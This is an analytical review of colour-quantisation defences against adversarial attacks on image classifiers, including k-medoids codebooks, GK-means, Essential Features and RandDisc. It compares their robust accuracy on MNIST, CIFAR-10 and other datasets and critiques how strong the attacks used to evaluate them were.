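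They also tried k-medoids, a close relative of k-means. It starts with k random pixels as codewords and adds up the distances from all pixels to their nearest codewords. It then tries replacing each codeword with each of the other pixels, and keeps any swap that lowers the total. The training images of CIFAR-10 contain about 4 million distinct colours, so with 300 codewords a full round would try 1.2 billion swaps. In practice, a defender would have to use a sample.

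k-means differs from k-medoids in two ways: it squares the distances, and its codewords are means, which need not match any real pixel. Both make it more sensitive to outliers. If nine pixels have the value 10 and one has the value 110, their mean is 20 but their medoid is 10. Chen and colleagues did try k-means, found that it performed worse, and left out the results. Their k-medoids figures are therefore the closest available evidence on how a k-means codebook for a whole dataset would do.

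### Separability and representativity

Chen and colleagues want a codebook to have two properties. Separability means the codewords are far enough apart that a perturbation cannot move a pixel from one to another. Representativity means some classifier can still be accurate on the quantised images. Neither k-means nor k-medoids guarantees separability. The density algorithm guarantees that any two codewords are more than r apart, but this protects only pixels that are close to a codeword.

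To see how close, take two codewords a distance D apart and a pixel on the line between them, at distance a from the nearer one. An attacker who moves the pixel by ε towards the other codeword fails if a + ε is less than D − a − ε, which means

a < D/2 − ε

With ε = 8 grey levels and D = 64, a pixel is safe if it lies within 24 levels of its codeword. With D = 17, it is safe only within half a level, so it has to match the codeword exactly. All of the paper's density codebooks with 100 or more colours used r = 16, which guarantees only D = 17.

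This conflict doesn't arise with MNIST because two codewords can represent nearly all of its pixels. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

CIFAR-10, by contrast, contains 4 million colours, almost a quarter of those that three 8-bit channels can express. When Chen and colleagues plotted a sample of them, they saw a dense band of greys rather than separate clusters. The density algorithm picks its codewords along this band, which leaves strong colours far from any codeword. With more codewords, pixels are closer to their codewords, but the codewords are also closer to one another.

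The next table shows how this affects CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. The middle column is for a normally trained classifier that Chen and colleagues trained further on quantised images.

| Codewords | Normal training, ε = 2/255 | Normal training, then retrained, ε = 2/255 | Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.2%, 15.9% | 68.5%, 46.7% | 63.2%, 24.4% |
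| 10 | 42.7%, 16.4% | 81.6%, 43.4% | 78.3%, 34.7% |
| 50 | 67.7%, 12.5% | 89.7%, 37.1% | 84.3%, 39.5% |
| 100 | 86.3%, 7.6% | 92.8%, 23.9% | 86.0%, 42.5% |
| 300 | 91.3%, 7.6% | 94.4%, 20.5% | 87.3%, 46.9% |
| No quantisation | 95.01%, 4.20% | – | 87.25%, 45.50% |

Without retraining, the normally trained classifier reaches 16.4% robust accuracy only by losing more than half of its clean accuracy. The adversarially trained classifier is more accurate with more codewords, both on clean images and under attack, so it does best with the codebook that changes the images least. Chen and colleagues suggest that its training images lie further from the points where its label changes, so extra codewords restore useful detail while giving the attacker little help.

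Retraining helps much more. With 50 codewords, it raises robust accuracy from 4.20% to 37.1% and lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points. Adversarial training alone still gives higher robust accuracy, and at four times the budget. Fitting the codewords to the data seems to contribute little to the improvement. After retraining, five learned colours gave 79.9% clean and 46.0% robust accuracy, about the same as an eight-colour grid with two levels per channel.

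Chen and colleagues also ran adversarial training on quantised images. With 50 or 300 codewords, the classifier withstood the attack on more than 98% of its training images but fewer than half of the test images. They suspect there was too little training data. Adversarial training corrects the classifier's labels for the quantised images that an attacker can reach from the training set, and an attacker who starts from a test image may reach quite different ones.

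### Results on five datasets

The attack was the same as for rounding, except that the soft assignment used the learned codewords. Each accuracy cell in the table below lists the results without quantisation, with the density codebook and with the k-medoids codebook, in that order. None of these classifiers was retrained.

| Dataset and training | ε | Steps | k | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
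|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 99.17 / 98.81 / 98.81 | 0.00 / 75.35 / 75.43 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 98.40 / 98.17 / 98.17 | 92.72 / 97.24 / 97.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, normal | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 91.18 / 77.18 / 82.45 | 0.00 / 38.07 / 48.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 86.26 / 82.68 / 84.84 | 71.53 / 66.52 / 73.63 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 2/255 | 40 | 300 | 95.01 / 91.30 / 92.73 | 4.20 / 7.60 / 8.56 |
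| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 40 | 300 | 87.25 / 87.30 / 86.97 | 45.50 / 46.90 / 46.68 |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 8/255 | 40 | 300 | 94.11 / 93.96 / 93.98 | 74.34 / 75.31 / 75.56 |
| ImageNet, normal | 1/255 | 1 | 300 | 94.50 / 89.30 / 92.30 | 27.50 / 34.80 / 33.80 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 4/255 | 10 | 300 | 96.40 / 94.20 / 94.90 | 5.20 / 14.10 / 12.20 |

The best evidence for fitting codewords to the data comes from Fashion-MNIST. The density codebook gave the same figures as rounding to black and white, so it probably splits the greys at the same place. Compared with those two methods, k-medoids raised robust accuracy by about 10 points for the normally trained classifier and 7 for the adversarially trained one, and it raised clean accuracy for both, presumably because it split the greys at a better place than the middle of the scale. On MNIST, where the middle is already a good place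 to split, learning the codewords made almost no difference.

For CIFAR-10, the fairest comparison is between codebooks with nearly the same clean accuracy. With a grid of 16 levels per channel, or 4,096 colours, the normally trained classifier had 92.71% clean accuracy and 6.72% robust accuracy. With 300 colours chosen by k-medoids, it had 92.73% and 8.56%. Fitting the codebook to the data greatly reduced the number of colours needed, but it still blocked few attacks.

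The 1.4-point gain for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier is too small to mean much, because Chen and colleagues tested the 300-colour density codebook on 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. The k-medoids codebook showed a similar gain, but BPDA may again have weakened the attack slightly. The adversarially trained GTSRB classifier also gained only about a point. With 50 density-based codewords, the normally trained GTSRB classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 7.83% to 26.42%, while its clean accuracy fell from 97.35% to 90.01%.

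The gains on ImageNet are larger, but the attacks there were the weakest. The attack on the normally trained classifier took a single step, which is also why 27.50% of the images were still classified correctly with no defence. One BPDA step is a very weak test of the codebook, and the ten steps used on the adversarially trained classifier are also few.

In *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) tested the same kind of fixed codebook on other adversarially trained classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the codebook raised robust accuracy from 51.72% to 52.91% under an L∞ attack, close to the original result, and from 20.15% to 26.42% under an L2 attack.

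A result on MNIST casts some doubt on the L2 figures. The fixed codebook kept 28.75% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 13.0% under Square Attack, so its robustness was lower than the gradient attack indicated. Low accuracy is unsurprising with an L2 budget this large. Feng and colleagues set it to 8.4, the length of a change of 0.3 in all 784 pixels. Within that budget, an attacker can move 282 pixels by 0.5 each, enough to take them from black to the border.

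### When pixels do form clusters

Chen and colleagues also proved that a learned codebook works under certain conditions. In their idealised model, every image begins as a skeleton in which each pixel is an exact copy of one of k true codewords. The codewords are equally common overall and at least Γ apart. Each pixel then receives noise that follows a bell-shaped distribution of width σ and never exceeds Γ/8.

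The defender sees only the noisy images but can approximately recover the true codewords. Given enough training pixels, the density algorithm with r = 2ν very probably finds every true codeword to within ν if Γ is greater than 16ν. With unlimited data, ν would be σ√(ln k), which is 0.83σ for two codewords and 2.4σ for 300.

Three things can separate an attacked pixel from its learned codeword: the noise (at most Γ/8), the attacker's change (at most ε) and the error in the codeword (at most ν). As long as they add up to less than Γ/2, the pixel stays nearest to the right codeword. The defence therefore holds if

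ε < 3Γ/8 − ν

Since Γ is greater than 16ν, this is true for any ε up to 5ν. Chen and colleagues call this a fivefold boost, because a classifier that tolerates errors of ν in the codewords becomes robust to attacks of size 5ν.

The factor of five depends on the assumed gap between codewords. If Γ were 32ν, the same formula would give a factor of 11. The comparison also understates the defence's benefit in this idealised setting. No permitted attack changes any pixel's codeword, so T(z) equals T(x) and the attack has no effect. The classifier only has to cope with the small, constant error from the codebook.

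However, real images have to meet the premises. MNIST comes close, with Γ near 1, although the 6% of pixels in the middle of the scale exceed the noise limit. CIFAR-10 with 300 codewords does not come close. In an 8-bit colour space, 300 colours cannot all be more than 42 levels apart, so the noise could be at most 5 levels per channel. Each cluster would then contain up to 11³ = 1,331 colours, and all 300 together fewer than 400,000. The training images contain ten times as many colours. Chen and colleagues note that the noise only has to be small with high probability, so a few stray colours would do no harm, but their plots don't show clusters surrounded by strays.

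### A certificate for each image

The defender can use the same reasoning to certify individual images without assuming anything about how they arose. For each pixel, the defender lists the codewords an attacker could move it to. A change of ε can take the pixel at most ε further from its nearest codeword and at most ε closer to another, so a codeword is out of reach if it is at least 2ε further from the pixel than the nearest one is.

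With codewords of 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, a pixel of 0.3 always becomes 0, while a pixel of 0.45 could become either. If an image has three pixels that could become either, T can produce 2³ = 8 different images from it. The defender runs the classifier on all eight. If it labels them all correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed, because the classifier only ever receives one of these eight images.

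Chen and colleagues applied this to the 10,000 MNIST test images, using the adversarially trained classifier and the density codebook. They gave up on any image with more than about a billion possible outcomes, or more than about 34 million at the largest budgets.

| ε | Certified | At least one outcome misclassified | Too many outcomes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
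| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1 the certificate covers more than 94.18% of the images. The best earlier figure Chen and colleagues knew of was 94.18%, from a considerably more complicated method. At ε = 0.3, the budget in the attack experiments, the certificate covers only 4.31%, while the attack left 97.24% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy on the test set could be anywhere between these two figures. Coverage falls because the checking takes too much computation, and hardly ever because the defender finds an error. Even the median image has 47 changeable pixels, which give 2⁴⁷ possible outcomes, or about 141 trillion.

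The paper also extends the result from the test images to all images of the same kind, with 99% confidence. Its formula reduces the certified share by 1.5% of its value, but Hoeffding's inequality, on which the formula is based, requires subtracting 1.5 percentage points. Correcting this barely changes the result at ε = 0.1, from 94.97% to 94.91%, but lowers it from 4.24% to 2.79% at ε = 0.3.

A certificate of this kind covers only changes within the L∞ budget. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, reducing MNIST images to black and white made a normally trained classifier about as robust to L∞ attacks as adversarial training did. But rotating the digits by 20° and flipping five random pixels in each reduced the accuracy of both classifiers to below 50%.

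Certifying ever larger budgets does not help either. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a thresholded MNIST classifier that withstands changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. Some changes made people read a different digit, but thresholding made the original and altered images identical, so the classifier confidently kept the old label, which was now wrong.

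Chen and colleagues did not compute a certificate for CIFAR-10, only the number of possible outcomes. With 300 codewords, the median image has about 300²⁷⁶ possible outcomes, a 684-digit number. There would be about as many if each of the image's 1,024 pixels could reach between four and five codewords.

### How far the negative result reaches

Chen and colleagues conclude that quantising pixels is unlikely to make a non-robust classifier robust on any but the simplest datasets. Their measurements support this for the codebooks and datasets they tried. Their proofs show only when a codebook succeeds, so they do not support the conclusion or rule out a codebook that works on CIFAR-10.

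The general claim rests on an informal argument, which an image with one pixel can again illustrate. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. With 10 codewords, each covers about ten stripes, half from each class, so accuracy is no better than guessing. With 100 codewords, one per stripe, accuracy is perfect, but a change of 0.01 moves the pixel into the wrong class. Chen and colleagues assume that a normally trained classifier similarly divides the space all around an image into small regions with different labels. If so, a codebook fine enough to preserve accuracy gives the attacker so many possible outcomes that one very probably falls in a wrong region.

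This is plausible, but it assumes without proof that the wrong regions are so widespread. Attacks show only that there is usually a wrong region somewhere near an image. The number of outcomes doesn't settle the matter either. Without quantisation, an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can choose among up to 17 values for each of 3,072 numbers, which gives far more outcomes than 300²⁷⁶. Yet the adversarially trained classifier withstands the attack on 45.50% of the images. The argument therefore depends on the classifier already being fragile. It also applies less clearly to classifiers retrained on quantised images, which gained the most.

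The account based on separability implies that the distribution of pixel values matters, and independent evidence supports this. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) used the same certified training method on ordinary MNIST images and on a version rounded to black and white. They could not prove robustness for 3.00% of the rounded test images, compared with 37.70% of the ordinary ones. They also made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by pushing its pixel values towards 0 and 1. Normally trained classifiers had similar clean accuracy on all these versions, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones varied significantly. The attacker perturbed images that were already rounded or shifted, so these experiments do not test quantisation as a defence. Ding and colleagues examined several explanations but found no definitive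 one.

Chen and colleagues also say that their arguments extend to defences that quantise square patches of pixels, though they ran no experiments on patches. The defender can still count outcomes by counting the codeword patches within the attacker's reach for each patch and multiplying the counts. However, the finding that CIFAR-10 has no well-separated clusters does not carry over, because it concerns single colours, and patches could be distributed differently.

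Using larger elements doesn't automatically help. Changing every value in an 8 × 8 grey patch by ε moves the patch a Euclidean distance of 8ε, but two patches that differ by D in every value are 8D apart, so the ratio of noise to separation is the same as for single pixels. Patches also vary far more than colours do, so representing them well probably takes a much larger codebook.

The argument concerns a single codebook shared by every image. Feng and colleagues reply that one image often contains only a few, well-separated colours even when the whole dataset does not, and that each image should therefore have its own codebook.

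## Running k-means on each image

A few greys and greens may be enough to represent an aerial photograph of an airfield. A defender who makes a codebook for that image alone can place codewords exactly on those colours and leave wide gaps everywhere else. But the codewords then come from pixels the attacker may have altered.

Jalalpour, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Image Processing Techniques to Thwart Adversarial Attacks in Image Classification*, proposed a defence of this kind called GK-means:

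1. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted mean of its neighbourhood in which nearer pixels count for more.
2. Run k-means on the colours of the blurred pixels to find k centres.
3. Replace each blurred pixel with its nearest centre.

Fast GK-means finds the cluster centres on a small thumbnail, then uses them for the full-size image. Another variant reduced the colours without k-means and was less accurate.

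### GK-means on ImageNet photographs

In *Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation*, three of the four researchers compared both versions with simpler defences. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, chosen the same way as in the original paper, and reduced each to 128 colours. The attacks were DeepFool and IFGSM, the repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. The table shows the share of attacked images that each network classified correctly.

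| Defence | Inception-v3, DeepFool | Inception-v3, IFGSM | ResNet-50, DeepFool | ResNet-50, IFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 0.85% | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| JPEG compression | 88.45% | 35.75% | 91.35% | 38% |
| Gaussian blur | 88.3% | 76.45% | 88.7% | 77.15% |
| GK-means | 91.5% | 87% | 85.2% | 80.65% |
| Fast GK-means | 90.85% | 86.95% | 84.7% | 80.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the blur. Under IFGSM, GK-means scores 10.6 points higher than blurring alone on Inception-v3 and 3.5 points higher on ResNet-50. Under DeepFool, it scores 3.5 points lower than blurring alone on ResNet-50, and JPEG compression beats both. The DeepFool results are weak evidence about clustering, because DeepFool changes the image so little that almost any disturbance can undo the attack.

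None of these attacks was adaptive, because the researchers attacked the undefended networks and then applied the defences to the resulting images. They also did not report accuracy on clean images, so the effect on accuracy of reducing a photograph to 128 colours is unknown.

The same paper replaced the fixed blur with one that blurs less near edges. With this blur and the fast version of k-means, accuracy on Inception-v3 reached 94.1% under DeepFool and 88.45% under IFGSM. With ordinary k-means and the same blur settings, accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower across the two networks and attacks, which is odd because the fast version is supposed to approximate the ordinary one. The researchers attribute this to heavy blurring, which they say stops k-means from finding representative colours, but that would seem to apply to a thumbnail as well. They also chose the blur settings by their accuracy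 on these same attacked images, so the best figures are somewhat optimistic.

### What averaging removes

Taking the mean of a group cancels most random noise, but not a shift that all the pixels share. In a group of 1,000 pixels, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels typically moves the centre by 8/√1,000, or about 0.25 levels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can move the centre by 8 by shifting every pixel in the same direction.

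Blurring has the same weakness. A common 5 × 5 Gaussian filter uses the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, divided by 16, in each direction. It reduces independent noise of 8 levels to 2.2 levels and erases a checkerboard of +8 and −8. But if the attacker brightens a whole region by 8, the inside of the region stays 8 levels brighter.

Averaging limits the attacker somewhat. Suppose again that the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights of equal size and random signs. Without clustering, the attacker can use the 1,000 pixels to shift the score by 1,000 times the effect of a single pixel. With clustering, if no pixel changes group, the attacker can change only the group's average colour. The positive and negative weights then mostly cancel, so the score typically shifts by about √1,000, or 32, times the effect of a single pixel.

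Clustering weakens random noise by the same factor. The noise's typical effect on the score falls from 32 times that of a single pixel to that of one pixel, so the attacker keeps a 32-fold advantage over random noise of the same size. In a real network, pixels of similar colour often belong to the same object and probably have related weights, so their weights cancel less and the attacker keeps more control than this calculation suggests.

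The attacker can also make pixels change groups, which is easier when the codebook is computed from the image itself. Suppose half of an image's pixels are near 100 and the other half near 140, so the border between the groups is at 120. With a fixed codebook and a budget of 8, a pixel of 105 can't cross the border because it can only reach 113. If k-means runs on the image, the attacker can lower almost every pixel by 8, which moves the centres to about 92 and 132 and the border to about 112. Raising the pixel of 105 to 113 now takes it across the border, and it becomes about 132. This nearly doubles the attacker's reach from 8 levels to almost 16, but only for a minority of pixels, because the rest must be shifted in the opposite direction to move the centres.

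A tiny change to the pixels can shift every codeword. Suppose an image has three equally large groups of pixels, at levels 60, 119 and 180, and k = 2. Merging the two darker groups gives the lowest J, with codewords of 89.5 and 180. If the attacker raises the middle group by 2 levels, to 121, merging it with the lightest group gives a lower J, and the codewords become 60 and 150.5. The codeword for the middle group's pixels moves by 61 levels, and the codewords for the other pixels move by 29.5.

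Even against random noise, clustering helps only if k is not much larger than the number of real colours. Suppose k-means places two centres in an evenly grey area with a true value of 100 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels. The centres settle at about 93.6 and 106.4, the means of the two halves of the bell curve, so every pixel is still 6.4 levels from its true value. With 128 centres for one photograph, k-means probably uses some for splits like this, which is a good reason to blur first. Running k-means on a thumbnail also helps, because averaging each 8 × 8 block into one pixel makes independent noise eight times weaker.

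### Essential Features

Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Essential Features*, combined k-means with a blur that adapts to the image. This was the title of the first version of their paper on content-adaptive pixel discretisation, and they kept it as the name of the defence. In the later version, the defence works like this:

1. Measure the strength of the edges at every pixel with a Sobel filter, which compares brightness on either side horizontally and vertically. Smooth the resulting map slightly.
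2. Blur the image, using a wide filter where edges are weak and a narrow one where they are strong. CIFAR-10 images get filters 5, 3 or 1 pixels wide (a width of 1 means no blur), and 256 × 256 images get widths of 13, 7 or 3.
3. Shrink the image to a 32 × 32 thumbnail and divide the colour space into cubes with sides of 16 levels, which supply the starting centres.
4. Run k-means on the thumbnail for 20 rounds, and remove centres that are closer than d = 3ε to another centre.
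5. Replace each pixel of the blurred image with the nearest remaining centre.

Feng and colleagues hoped to heavily blur the inside of an object, where an attacker would otherwise hide a perturbation, without losing the object's outline. They set the edge thresholds so that an attacker limited to the L∞ budget couldn't create an edge strong enough to switch the blur to a narrower filter. An attacker may still be able to weaken an existing edge that is just above a threshold.

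The minimum distance d between centres is meant to keep the groups apart. With ε = 8, d is 24 levels, so two pixels that start at neighbouring centres and each move 8 levels towards the other are still 8 levels apart. This assumes the centres stay fixed. If they start at 100 and 124, an attacker who lowers nearly all pixels by 8 moves the centres to 92 and 116, and the border between the groups to 104. The attacker can then raise a pixel from 100 to 108, which puts it in the lighter group.

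### A guarantee for two-colour digits

The centres have to be more than 4ε apart to rule this out, and Feng and colleagues proved that this separation is enough in a simple setting. They start with MNIST digits in pure black and white and recolour each image with two greys at least w apart, which can differ between images. If the attacker's L∞ budget is below w/4, clustering still assigns all the originally darker pixels to one codeword and all the lighter ones to the other.

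To prove this, call the two greys c₁ and c₂. After the attack, every dark pixel is below c₁ + w/4 and every light pixel is above c₂ − w/4. The border is halfway between two codewords, one in each of these ranges. It started midway between c₁ and c₂, at least w/2 from each. Each codeword moves by less than w/4, so the border does too. It therefore stays at least w/4 from both greys, in the gap between the dark and the light pixels. For example, with greys of 100 and 140 and a budget of 9 levels, the dark pixels reach at most 109, the light ones are at least 131, and the border stays between 111 and 129.

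This argument holds only if each group contains one codeword, and k-means alone does not ensure that. Suppose the image has 650 dark pixels at 100 and 134 light ones at 140. The attacker lowers half of the dark pixels to 91, raises the other half to 109 and lowers the light ones to 131. The correct grouping then has J = 52,650, but grouping the raised dark pixels with the light ones gives about 45,900. A defender who runs k-means from several starts and keeps the lowest J would choose the wrong grouping. The minimum distance helps here, because the wrong grouping's centres are only about 24 levels apart, which is less than 3ε = 27.

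No fixed codebook has the same guarantee. For any two neighbouring codewords, there is a two-grey image in which one grey lies exactly on the border between them. An attacker who can change each pixel by one level can leave one pixel of that grey unchanged and raise the others, which splits a uniform area between the two codewords. The classifier may still give the right label, but the proof does not guarantee this.

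To extend the result to accuracy, Feng and colleagues recolour the darker codeword black and the lighter one white. The classifier then receives exactly the original black-and-white digit, so its robust accuracy on the recoloured images equals its clean accuracy on the originals. Without this step, the attacker could still shift the two greys, and the classifier would receive the shifted colours.

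The theorem proves that a codebook fitted to each image can work where no fixed codebook has a guarantee, but only when every image consists of two flat colours that are far enough apart. Even ordinary MNIST digits don't meet this condition, because the edges of their strokes fade through intermediate greys. Photographs don't meet it either, since they have far more than two colours, with shading between them. A photograph's colours also can't all be mapped to black and white, because the colours carry information.

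### Measured results on photographs

Feng and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, RESISC45 (aerial and satellite photographs in 45 classes) and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. All networks in the table were adversarially trained with ATTA, which saves time by carrying perturbations over from one pass through the training data to the next. The networks with blurring or clustering were trained with that preprocessing in place. ε was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and RESISC45 and 4/255 for Imagenette.

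| Dataset | Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 | Robust accuracy, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 85.43% | 20.15% | 51.72% |
| | Blur | 83.78% | 23.15% | 50.05% |
| | Clustering | 85.27% | 29.45% | 50.14% |
| | Both | 84.52% | 38.46% | 51.97% |
| RESISC45 | None | 82.00% | 12.09% | 43.89% |
| | Blur | 84.07% | 21.47% | 41.38% |
| | Clustering | 83.44% | 30.80% | 45.24% |
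| | Both | 88.24% | 52.44% | 53.33% |
| Imagenette | None | 93.58% | 65.50% | 75.97% |
| | Blur | 94.45% | 66.50% | 76.2% |
| | Clustering | 94.75% | 71.62% | 79.90% |
| | Both | 95.34% | 72.28% | 80.71% |

On CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks, clustering alone lowers robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Adding the blur raises it to 0.25 points above the network without preprocessing, a difference too small to matter. Clustering alone does slightly worse than a fixed codebook on both CIFAR-10 and RESISC45 under these attacks, so fitting the colours to each image brought no visible benefit.

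The gains are much larger under L2 attacks. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the combination of blurring and clustering. An L2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels drastically. Blurring spreads each isolated change over the surrounding pixels until the changed pixel is close to their colour again, and clustering then gives it the same codeword as its neighbours. In their example photograph of an island, the defence removes scattered black and pink dots.

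However, that attack targeted the network without the defence. An attacker who knows about the blur can make a drastic change that creates an edge, which leads to a narrower filter. With standard weights, a 13 × 13 filter reduces an isolated change of 200 levels to about 6 at its centre, but a 3 × 3 filter leaves 50. The edge thresholds are based on the L∞ budget and do not prevent this.

On RESISC45, combining clustering with the blur raises L∞ robust accuracy by 9.4 points, although clustering alone raises it by 1.4 and the blur alone lowers it by 2.5. Feng and colleagues attribute this gain to the images' higher resolution and large areas of similar colour, where heavy blurring does little harm. Clean accuracy also rises by 6 points, so part of the gain in robust accuracy may come from the network recognising the scenes better.

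The defence did not help on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. Robust accuracy under L∞ attacks fell from 78.24% to 76.45% with clustering alone and to 73.25% with both steps. Traffic signs can differ in a few small details, such as the first digit of a speed limit, and the blur can remove them. Some attacked signs would also confuse people, such as one where a limit of 80 looks like 50.

### How strong the attacks were

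Feng and colleagues attacked the defence using BPDA, with the identity standing in for k-means. They differentiated through the blur itself, treating the choice of filter at each pixel as fixed, and kept the PGD step with the highest loss. They also tried rewarding the attack for creating edges, rewarding it for using few colours, and replacing the identity with a soft assignment, but none of these did better.

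The identity leaves out the averaging, though. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss for 550 of a group's 1,000 pixels and lowers it equally fast for the other 450. PGD with the identity raises the 550 by 8 levels and lowers the 450 by 8, which moves the group's mean by only 0.8. As long as no pixel changes group, the correct derivative for every pixel is the average of the 1,000 separate derivatives. An attacker who averages the gradient over each group before taking its sign would raise every pixel and move the mean by 8, ten times as far.

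Feng and colleagues do not describe an attack of this kind, but they noticed that the perturbations their attack produced often formed a grid of blotches in large areas of similar colour, as one would expect if only changes to whole areas survive the defence.

As a check that doesn't use gradients, they ran Square Attack on 500 images, with 1,000 queries per image. The next table compares its L∞ results with PGD's.

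| Dataset | Attack | No preprocessing | Blur | Clustering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.72% | 50.05% | 50.14% | 51.97% |
| | Square Attack | 62.6% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| RESISC45 | PGD | 43.89% | 41.38% | 45.24% | 53.33% |
| | Square Attack | 63.8% | 64.2% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Imagenette | PGD | 75.97% | 76.2% | 79.90% | 80.71% |
| | Square Attack | 89.2% | 90.4% | 91.0% | 91.4% |

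Feng and colleagues compared Square Attack and PGD on each network separately. Square Attack did more damage only against the full defence on RESISC45, and the difference of less than 3 points was within the sampling error for 500 images. They concluded that their white-box attack, PGD, was reasonable.

The defence looks less favourable when the networks are compared with each other. On RESISC45 without preprocessing, Square Attack is far weaker than PGD, with accuracy 20 points higher. That is expected with so few queries, since Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000. Against the full defence, however, Square Attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does. The full defence is also the least accurate of the four options under Square Attack, 13 points below the network without preprocessing, or about four standard errors. On CIFAR-10 it is 6 points below, or about two standard errors.

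The most likely explanation is that the preprocessing hinders PGD's use of gradients more than it hinders attacks in general. Square Attack shifts whole blocks of pixels in the same direction, and these blocks survive both blurring and averaging. The 9.4-point gain on RESISC45 is therefore doubtful, and a better white-box attack might remove most of it. Nobody has reported how many images withstand both attacks, but at most 50.6% of these 500 could. The evidence on Imagenette is more consistent because the preprocessing helps against both attacks.

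Feng and colleagues set the L2 budget for CIFAR-10 at 1.74, which, as on MNIST, is large enough to cover every change that the L∞ budget allows. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses 0.5, less than a third as much, so the 38.46% for CIFAR-10 has no direct counterpart there. ATTA had trained the networks against L∞ attacks, so the L2 baseline was only 20.15%, which left a lot of room for improvement.

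The L2 attack's steps were small for its perturbation budget. If it took 40 steps, as the L∞ attack did, it could move at most 2.0 on CIFAR-10 (0.05 per step) and 14.0 on RESISC45 (0.35 per step), where the budget was about 13.9. It would move that far only if every step pointed the same way, so an attack whose approximate gradients make it change direction would stop well short of the limit. Under Square Attack, the full defence raises accuracy on RESISC45 from 46.8% to 60.8%, which supports an L2 gain there, but on CIFAR-10 the two accuracies are close, at 62.2% and 63.6%.

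Another reason for caution is that the paper's results changed between versions. The first version reported 64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.07% for an adversarially trained network without the defence. On RESISC45, the figures were 58.13% and 35.71%. In the later version, the advantage on CIFAR-10 fell from about 18 points to 0.25. The two versions differ in their training method and probably in other details, so a stronger attack may not be the only cause of the drop, but the drop still shows that the original advantage was unreliable.

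### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training provides nearly all of the defence's L∞ robustness on CIFAR-10. When Feng and colleagues trained a network on clean images with the full preprocessing in place, it reached 91.11% clean accuracy but only 2.46% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 3.42% on RESISC45 and 30.85% on Imagenette, though the Imagenette attack had half the budget. The low figures on CIFAR-10 and RESISC45 also show that the attack with the identity works well against some networks that use the defence.

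Adversarial training without any clustering now achieves much higher accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model in the list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software has 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy, compared with 51.97% and 84.52% for Essential Features. Of the 75 robust models in the list, 66 have higher robust accuracy than Essential Features, including three from 2019, the year before it appeared. The list has hardly changed lately, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in the full online ranking for this ε, all published between 2018 and 2024.

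The leading model uses a WideResNet-94-16, and some of its lead comes from that network's very large size. The 16 listed models that use the smaller WideResNet-34-10 have robust accuracies from 44.83% to 62.83%, and 13 of them are above 51.97%.

The comparison still makes Essential Features look better than it should, because the ranking's figures come from harder tests than 40 steps of PGD. The ranking's default test is AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the benchmark's current standard tool. Croce and colleagues demonstrated the difference on 50 CIFAR-10 images, where one network had 58% accuracy under PGD and 52% under only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

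A defence that runs k-means on each image could not enter the ranking. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They make an exception for defences with a provable guarantee, but Essential Features has one only for the two-colour digits.

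## Adding random noise before clustering

In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) add Gaussian noise before clustering, so the codebook and the assignment of each pixel vary from run to run. This makes it harder for an attacker to know where the border between two codewords is, so the attacker can only change the probability that a pixel crosses it.

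### RandDisc step by step

Their defence, randomised discretisation or RandDisc, treats each image separately and works with any existing classifier:

1. Pick s pixels at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to each.
2. Choose k of these noisy pixels as codewords.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of the image.
4. Replace each pixel with the codeword nearest to its noisy value.

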